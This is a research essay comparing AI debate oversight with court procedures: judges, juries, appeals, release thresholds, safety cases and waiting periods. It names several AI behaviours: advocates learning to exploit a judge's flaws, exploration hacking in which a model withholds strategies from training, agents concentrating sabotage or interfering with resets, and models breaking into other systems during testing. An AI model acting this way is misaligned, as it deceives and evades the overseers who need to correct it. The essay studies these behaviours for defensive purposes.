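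All three experiments show that optimising against a fixed judge can go wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimisation to find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. Adding an opponent with a word limit prevented it for the length of their runs, on problems with clear answers. Nobody has shown that this would work for a research report, where it is harder to tell a persuasive but wrong argument from a sound one.

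### Retraining the judge

If the problem is that the judge doesn't change, developers could retrain it as the advocates learn, so that a trick stops working soon after the advocates find it.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* shows the effect of retraining in a small experiment with images. The judge had to classify a picture after seeing only 4 of its 36 squares. An advocate who could see the whole picture chose all four squares in consultancy but only two in debate, where an opponent chose the other two.

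Across the six sets of pictures, the accuracy of consultants' answers fell by between 3.1% and 22.8% as the consultants got better at choosing squares that misled the frozen judge. Debate stayed about as accurate, but it was never more than 2.9% better than a consultant that chose squares at random, so the opponent seems mainly to have prevented a loss of accuracy.

Retraining removed most of debate's advantage. The retrained judges learned from pictures the advocates had chosen to reveal, so they could take into account how the advocates made those choices. On handwritten digits, one retrained judge was right 95.8% of the time with a consultant and 92.3% with the best version of debate, compared with about 60.6% for a frozen judge shown random squares. A judge that understands how an interested party selects evidence may not need a second party, as Milgrom and Roberts found in their model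 of disclosure.

The experimenters could retrain the judge because they knew what was in every picture. Developers who need debate don't have the right answers. They could retrain on human verdicts instead, but the judge would learn people's mistakes, including the sensitivity to rhetorical tricks that Liu and colleagues measured. Designing supervision that limits such mistakes is an open problem in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda.

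The same experiment also used quantilization, a remedy that limits how hard the advocate optimises. The advocate picks at random from a top fraction of its options, ranked by how convincing the judge would find them, instead of always choosing the most convincing squares. With a frozen judge, reducing optimisation this way reduced exploitation. But a developer has to decide how much optimisation to allow, and without correct answers to check against, that is as difficult as knowing when to stop training.

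### Rotating judges

A developer could also copy the courts and assign each debate to a judge at random. Suppose a trick fools one of ten judges. An advocate that uses it wins 10% of debates, and training will discourage it if honest answers win more often than that. Training would still favor the trick on problems so hard that an honest attempt wins only 5% of the time.

Replacing the judge at intervals, by contrast, can stop a trick from becoming a habit. In the earlier example, where the odds of using a trick grow by 10% a round, the advocate would use it only 6% of the time after 20 rounds. If the developer then brought in a judge without the flaw the trick exploits, the trick would no longer be rewarded, but if the new judge had the same flaw, the advocate's use of it would keep growing from 6%.

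Both methods therefore depend on judges having different flaws, and AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model called Jev had been confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three large language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these shared errors may be faults in the answer key, but rotating from Jev to those models would not have stopped a trick that relied on a real one.

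Rotating judges could still block the crudest tricks. If Alice can fool a judge by impersonating it, that judge may have a weakness that other models lack. Kenton and colleagues used only one type of judge at a time, so they couldn't tell which of Alice's tricks would have worked on other types.

### Juries

Courts also have several people decide one verdict. Calling new jurors for each case further protects a trial jury against repeated play. A trial lawyer can learn what persuades people in general, but can't study the quirks of the same twelve jurors over hundreds of trials.

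Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) proposed juries as a defence in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes their argument that a dishonest advocate can win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, and that a varied jury may reduce this risk. They also stress that a jury must remain reliable on the worst questions advocates can steer it towards.

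The standard case for juries is arithmetical. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 98% of the time. If the judges always make the same errors, a majority vote is right 80% of the time, however many judges vote.

Juries made up of copies of one AI model are close to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly jurors' errors were correlated, on a scale from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. On one benchmark, juries of Qwen3 models scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and juries of MiniMax models about 0.7. Under the paper's statistical model, a correlation of 0.7 would cut the accuracy of the three-judge jury from 89.6% to 80.5%. At 0.95, the jury would be no better than one judge. Juries that mixed models also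 fell short of what independent errors would predict.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested every possible jury of three drawn from five of the best small judge models. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury improved on that by 0.06 percentage points. The judges had reference answers to compare the solutions with, so their task was easier than overseeing a system that knows more than they do. Letting the models discuss their verdicts made them less accurate in every arrangement tested.

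### Panels of people and panels of models

Human panels look better at first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also combined people's verdicts into group votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it when votes were weighted by each person's confidence, and from 43.1% to 62.5% when votes counted equally.

Most of that gain seems to have come from the debate, not from voting. People in the discussion groups improved individually from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, and were at 62.2% after discussing it. The significance test compared the groups before and after the debate, not groups with individuals. Weighted voting may add a few points, but the study was too small to establish that.

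Neither ordinary nor weighted voting produced a significant gain for AI panels, and seven judges did no better than three. The panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold a true belief about the subject and some a false one.

When the copies had to agree, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, largely because panels in which most judges started with the right answer abandoned it. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, a lone judge was more likely to give up a right answer (26% of the time) than to correct a wrong one (18%). These results suggest that developers shouldn't require copies of a model to reach a unanimous verdict, as US criminal juries must.

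Panels of different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and a judge in the minority was more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. The researchers also gave these judges different demographic backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. They didn't test voting among different models, which a developer would probably try first.

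None of these panels faced advocates that had trained against them. An advocate trained on a jury's verdicts would be rewarded most for exploiting errors that a majority of jurors share, so the mistakes left in its arguments after training would be the ones the jury was least able to catch. An average gain of a few points on ordinary debates is weak evidence of how a jury would do against such an advocate. Human juries called for a single debate would be harder for an advocate to learn to exploit, but no developer could assemble a new one for every training verdict.

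### Auditing a long run without an answer key

The mathematics experiments do not settle whether an opponent can restrain an advocate over a long training run on the kind of question that needs debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, to judge whether answers to such questions are really improving. This would cost little, but the evidence on shared mistakes suggests this model might miss the same errors as the training judge. Human experts would be slower but more reliable auditors.

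Researchers could train a model to write research reports, with rewards from one frozen judge and no answer key. In one run, the judge would read only the report. In a second, it would also read a critic's response of up to 150 words. Training should continue well past the point where accuracy peaks in the run without a critic, since stopping early would hide the decline that debate is supposed to prevent. A third run would assign each debate at random to one of several judges from different developers.

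Experts would then examine a random sample of reports from the beginning, middle and end of every run, spending a day or more on each without knowing which run it came from. Their verdicts must not feed back into training, or the model would start learning to persuade the experts as well. To detect a fall in the share of sound reports from 75% to 65%, they would need to examine about 330 reports from each of the two stages being compared. At a day each, that is 660 days of expert work per run, which is expensive but within reach of a large AI company.

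The main result is the gap between how often the judge approves a report and how often the experts do. If the gap widened without a critic but stayed level with one, debate would have passed the test that mathematics could not provide. If it widened even with a critic, the critic would have failed to make up for the judge's lack of memory. If only random assignment of judges kept it level, developers would have a reason to copy that court rule, provided they could keep finding judges with different flaws.

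## Verdicts that cannot be appealed after deployment

A party who loses in court can usually ask a higher court to review the case, and can sometimes get the judgment suspended in the meantime. Developers of AI debate can do much more to revise a training verdict, because they can replay the debate and retrain the model. But if other people have copies of a released system, a mistaken decision to release it may be impossible to correct.

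### How appeals correct errors

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that allowing appeals can cost less than making every trial more careful. Losing litigants often know when a judge has got something wrong, and the higher court only has to hear the cases they bring. The litigants' knowledge also explains why they start appeals, instead of higher courts choosing which cases to reconsider. Schwartz (2009), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, asks whether a legal system would do better to make its trial courts less prone to error. Developers face the same choice between improving the first judge and adding a second review.

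If an appeal costs $20,000 and correcting a mistake is worth $100,000, a full hearing is worthwhile only when the chance of reversal is above 20%. Shavell (2010) uses similar reasoning to derive two thresholds for the chance of reversal. Below the lower one, the appeal isn't worth considering. Between the two, the higher court should first decide whether to take the case, which can save the cost of a full appeal.

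Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal can also improve the first judge's decisions, even when nobody appeals, because judges have a reason to avoid bad decisions they expect to be appealed. The threat can't change how a frozen judge model decides.

Appeals can take years, and a higher court may be unable to undo a judgment once it has been carried out. Courts can therefore grant a stay, which suspends the judgment during the appeal. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how much a stay would hurt others, and the public interest. The case was about deportation, which the Court did not consider automatically irreparable because people who won their appeals could return. In 2012 the government told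 the Court that its process for returning people might not have worked as consistently as its brief had implied, so the Court may have misjudged how reversible deportation was.

Deadlines and other finality rules also limit appeals. They eventually close a case so that people can rely on the result, even if it is wrong. The US ban on double jeopardy prevents prosecutors from appealing an acquittal. Convicted defendants can appeal, but *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* notes that US appeals mostly concern procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone. Exonerations usually come later, for example when compelling new evidence emerges.

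### Wrongful death sentences

Nobody can reverse an execution, so US courts review death sentences more thoroughly than any others. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) used the results of those reviews to estimate how often the defendants were innocent.

Counting exonerations would underestimate the rate of wrongful convictions. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, only 117 (1.6%) were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. Many of the others had arrived on death row recently. More than a third had left death row but stayed in prison, typically with a life sentence, and their cases no longer received the same attention.

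Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. They estimated that if everyone had remained under threat of execution, 4.1% would have been exonerated within 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent.

Exonerations came an average of 10.1 years after conviction, and one took 33 years. Gross and colleagues think it almost certain that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent, even though courts tend to move doubtful cases off death row.

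Prisoners whose death sentences were reduced were exonerated at about one-eighth of the rate on death row, even though Gross and colleagues believe they were more likely to be innocent than those who stayed. The number of known errors evidently depends a great deal on how hard people look for them. A released AI model with few known faults may be safe, or its developer may have stopped looking for faults and moved on to the next model. The 4.1% figure is not evidence about AI, and Gross and colleagues warn against applying it even to other crimes.

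### Reopening a training verdict

A developer can restart both advocates from saved copies that have no memory of the first run, whereas witnesses at a retrial remember the first trial. The developer can then change a single argument, or show exactly the same transcript to another judge. If a batch of verdicts turns out to be wrong, the developer can go back to the version of the model saved before those verdicts and train it again with a better judge. An appeal court can't give back years spent in prison, but retraining removes what the model learned from the mistakes, although it takes computing time.

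Retraining a flawed model doesn't undo everything it has done. If it has already helped write training data for a newer model, the newer one may have learned the same mistakes.

Developers don't need to reopen every wrong verdict, because random errors largely cancel out. Suppose a judge gets 5% of 10,000 training debates wrong, and 500 of the debates depend on how a refund is counted in a set of accounts. If its errors are random, the judge gets about 25 of those 500 wrong. An advocate that counts refunds correctly still wins the other 475 or so, so the model learns to count them correctly.

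Now suppose the judge misreads every refund as a payment and gets everything else right. An advocate that counts refunds correctly loses all 500 debates, and the model learns to count refunds as payments. Both judges are 95% accurate, so developers can't tell them apart by overall accuracy. They have to find out which questions the judge gets wrong.

Letting advocates appeal might help with this. An advocate that loses because the judge misread a refund may know exactly what went wrong, like the litigants in Shavell's account, and could take the case to a slower and stronger judge. But if failed appeals carried no penalty, advocates would appeal every loss. Suppose a loss scores 0, a successful appeal raises that to 1, and a failed appeal subtracts 0.25. Appealing then raises an advocate's expected score only when the chance of reversal is above 20%, because 0.2 × 1 equals 0.8 × 0.25. Appeals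 would concentrate on the questions the first judge gets wrong, so developers would know what to correct.

Appeals to a second judge would not reveal errors that both judges make, since advocates would learn that those appeals fail. They also would not reveal errors that neither advocate recognises.

### How sure a developer should be before release

A developer that runs a system on its own computers can switch the system off, but can't undo what it has already done. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and no one can recall those copies after a later verdict.

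The rule against double jeopardy also makes a favourable verdict final, but it does so to protect defendants from repeated prosecution, even though some guilty people go free as a result. Publishing a model's weights makes approval final without protecting anyone. It also makes the more harmful mistake permanent, because a developer can later release a safe model it withheld but cannot recall a dangerous one it published.

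The cost of each mistake determines how sure the developer should be. Let p be the probability that the system is safe, H the harm from releasing an unsafe system, and D the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and holding the system back has an expected cost of p × D. Release is the better choice only if:

p > H / (H + D)

| Harm compared with the cost of delay | Probability of safety must exceed |
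|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |
| 9,999 times as large | 99.99% |

The first row matches the usual standard of proof in civil cases, where the claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

Whether a debate can meet the stricter standards depends partly on what the developer knew beforehand. The human judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were right in 84% of debates. Suppose a judge is that accurate on both safe and unsafe systems. If the system was as likely to be unsafe as safe before the debate, the judge's approval raises the probability that it is safe to 84%, far short of 99%. If the developer already had good reason to put that probability at 95%, approval raises it to 99%.

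With even starting odds, three approvals would raise the probability to 99.3% if the judges' errors were independent. If the judges always made the same errors, three approvals would raise it only to 84%, the same as one approval.

Delaying release may also do less harm than its opponents think. They often argue that Chinese developers would take the lead if US companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't closely follow US progress. Holding back US models would give Chinese developers less to learn from, so the article concludes that longer release delays would probably preserve the US lead and might widen it. If that is right, the threshold for release should be higher.

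A company may set its release threshold too low because other people bear much of the harm. If the total harm would be 99 times the cost of delay but the company would pay for only a tenth of that harm, it has a financial reason to release at 91% confidence instead of 99%.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Suppose the first judge wrongly approves 5% of systems, and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors. Only 1% of systems are then wrongly approved. But if the reviewer shares the blind spots that caused nine-tenths of the errors, it misses all of those, which make up 4.5% of systems, and catches 80% of the remaining 0.5%. In that case, 4.6% of systems are still wrongly approved.

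More reviewers with the same blind spots could not bring the rate below 4.5%. An independent reviewer that caught only 40% of errors would cut the rate to 3%, so independence can matter more than skill.

Overlap of nine-tenths is not far-fetched for AI judges, given how many of the judging model Jev's confident errors the larger language models repeated.

Courts have a similar problem, because appeal judges usually work from the record of the first trial. The role of new evidence in exonerations suggests that a reviewer also needs evidence the first judge didn't see. For an AI system, that means rerunning the code and collecting fresh data as well as rereading the debate.

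Outside reviewers need access to do this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess its safety practices and are meant to have roughly the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have let such evaluators in but haven't given them everything the companies promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

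### A safety case for correctable errors

Another approach is to use AI only where developers can correct its errors before they add up to serious harm. Buhl and colleagues develop this idea as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is the AI research agent that works in a closed datacentre and sends back papers. The argument makes four main claims:

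1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the model is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues suggest several possible checks, such as training Bob further while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the model wasn't holding back. They say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and call this a major gap.

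The second claim needs a protocol with formal guarantees and a judge without serious systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgements to be among the hardest parts to secure. They suggest testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known, but accept that the results may not carry over elsewhere.

The third claim depends on continuing to train the agent during deployment, through debates on its actions and with the same rewards as before. A model that behaved well only during its original training would therefore remain under the same pressure to behave well. Unlike an appeal, which can change the original judgment, retraining changes only the model's future behaviour and does not undo any damage from its earlier actions.

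For that reason, the fourth claim limits how much damage the errors can do. Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if a skilled adversary had chosen it. They then ask how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research, and whether it could take that many in one run.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. The chance of five or more bad actions is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one is 63%. In most runs, the agent could carry out sabotage that needs only one bad action, but it could rarely carry out sabotage that needs five.

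Errors may not be independent, because a model with harmful goals could concentrate its bad actions in a single run. Resetting the datacentre after each run makes it harder for the agent to coordinate over time. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying system.

If a single error can do great harm, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues think this is probably the situation with the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope developers could debate many possible actions before the system takes any of them, but are far from confident this would work. They don't think current techniques can support a strong case even in low-stakes settings. Their argument is about using an AI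 researcher under tight restrictions, and gives little support for publishing a powerful model's weights.

### Waiting periods and staged release

A waiting period can partly substitute for a stay. Amodei proposes that US law bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models until perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic announced a 14-day version in November 2026 as an experiment and may lengthen it.

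A stay normally lasts as long as the court needs it. A fixed waiting period ends on schedule, even if testers have found nothing only because they haven't had time to look properly. A judge also enforces a stay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic's rule exempts safety, security and alignment work, and that the company itself decides what qualifies.

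annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that would be easier to enforce. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because the problems of more capable models can take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version for a specific purpose, much as a court can lift a stay.

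Forecasters estimate that these waiting periods would slow AI development only a little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model from the same group, the AI Futures Project, and estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly less capable.

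Those estimates matter for slowing AI down, but a waiting period's value as a stay depends on what testers find during it. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a system is safe, releasing an unsafe one would cost $99 million, and each month of delay costs $1 million. The threshold for release is therefore 99%. If a month of testing has a 60% chance of exposing an unsafe system, a month without bad news raises the probability of safety to 97.9%. A second raises it to 99.2%, and the developer can release. But if the tests can't detect the kind of fault the system might have, two months without bad news leave the probability at 95%.

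Developers can find faults that tests miss by releasing a system in stages to more and more people. A developer might start with its own staff, then admit selected customers, and then open the system to everyone while still running it on its own computers. It can withdraw the system at any of these stages, but it cannot recall published weights, so publishing them should come last, if at all.

Developers disagree about which use of a model is riskier. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the waiting period should start only when the public gets access to the new model. He thinks a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next one. Public use would also give many more people a chance to notice faults. The argument works best for a model that the company can still withdraw.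 If the company had to publish the weights first, it would have to take an irreversible step to find out whether the model was safe.

Serious harm can also happen before release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that AI models have broken into other companies' systems during testing. A waiting period for testing therefore depends on a secure test environment, just as Buhl and colleagues' safety case depends on a closed datacentre.

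### Whether faults surface in time

How long a developer should wait depends on how quickly testers find faults. If they are equally likely to find a given fault on any day, the average time to discovery determines the share of faults they find during a waiting period.

| Average time to find a fault | Found in 14 days | Found in 60 days | Found in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 75% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
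| 60 days | 21% | 63% | 78% |
| 1 year | 4% | 15% | 22% |

Developers could estimate these times from models they have already released by recording when someone first discovered each serious fault. A simple average would be too low because a newer model may replace an old one within months, and people then stop looking for the old one's faults. Counting exonerations misses innocent prisoners for much the same reason. The survival analysis that Gross and colleagues used could correct for this by treating a replaced model like a patient who left a study early.

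Before release, a small team of testers might miss faults that millions of users later discover. To check this, researchers could give testers a model saved just before its release, without telling them which faults turned up later, and count how many of those faults they find in 14, 60 and 90 days. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 60% detection rate from an 80% rate would take about 80 faults in each group.

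The researchers should also work out when each fault could first have caused permanent harm, for instance by letting the model steal data or pass a hidden flaw to its successor. If testers usually find faults before that point, the results would show how long a waiting period needs to be. If they usually find them later, waiting would add little protection, and developers would need much stronger evidence before release or would have to restrict the system to uses where no single error can do lasting damage.

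Some faults will stay hidden throughout the study, but two teams working separately could estimate how many. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the standard estimate is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30 faults in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If the teams had the same blind spots, their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low. The teams should therefore come from different organisations and use different AI models in their tests.
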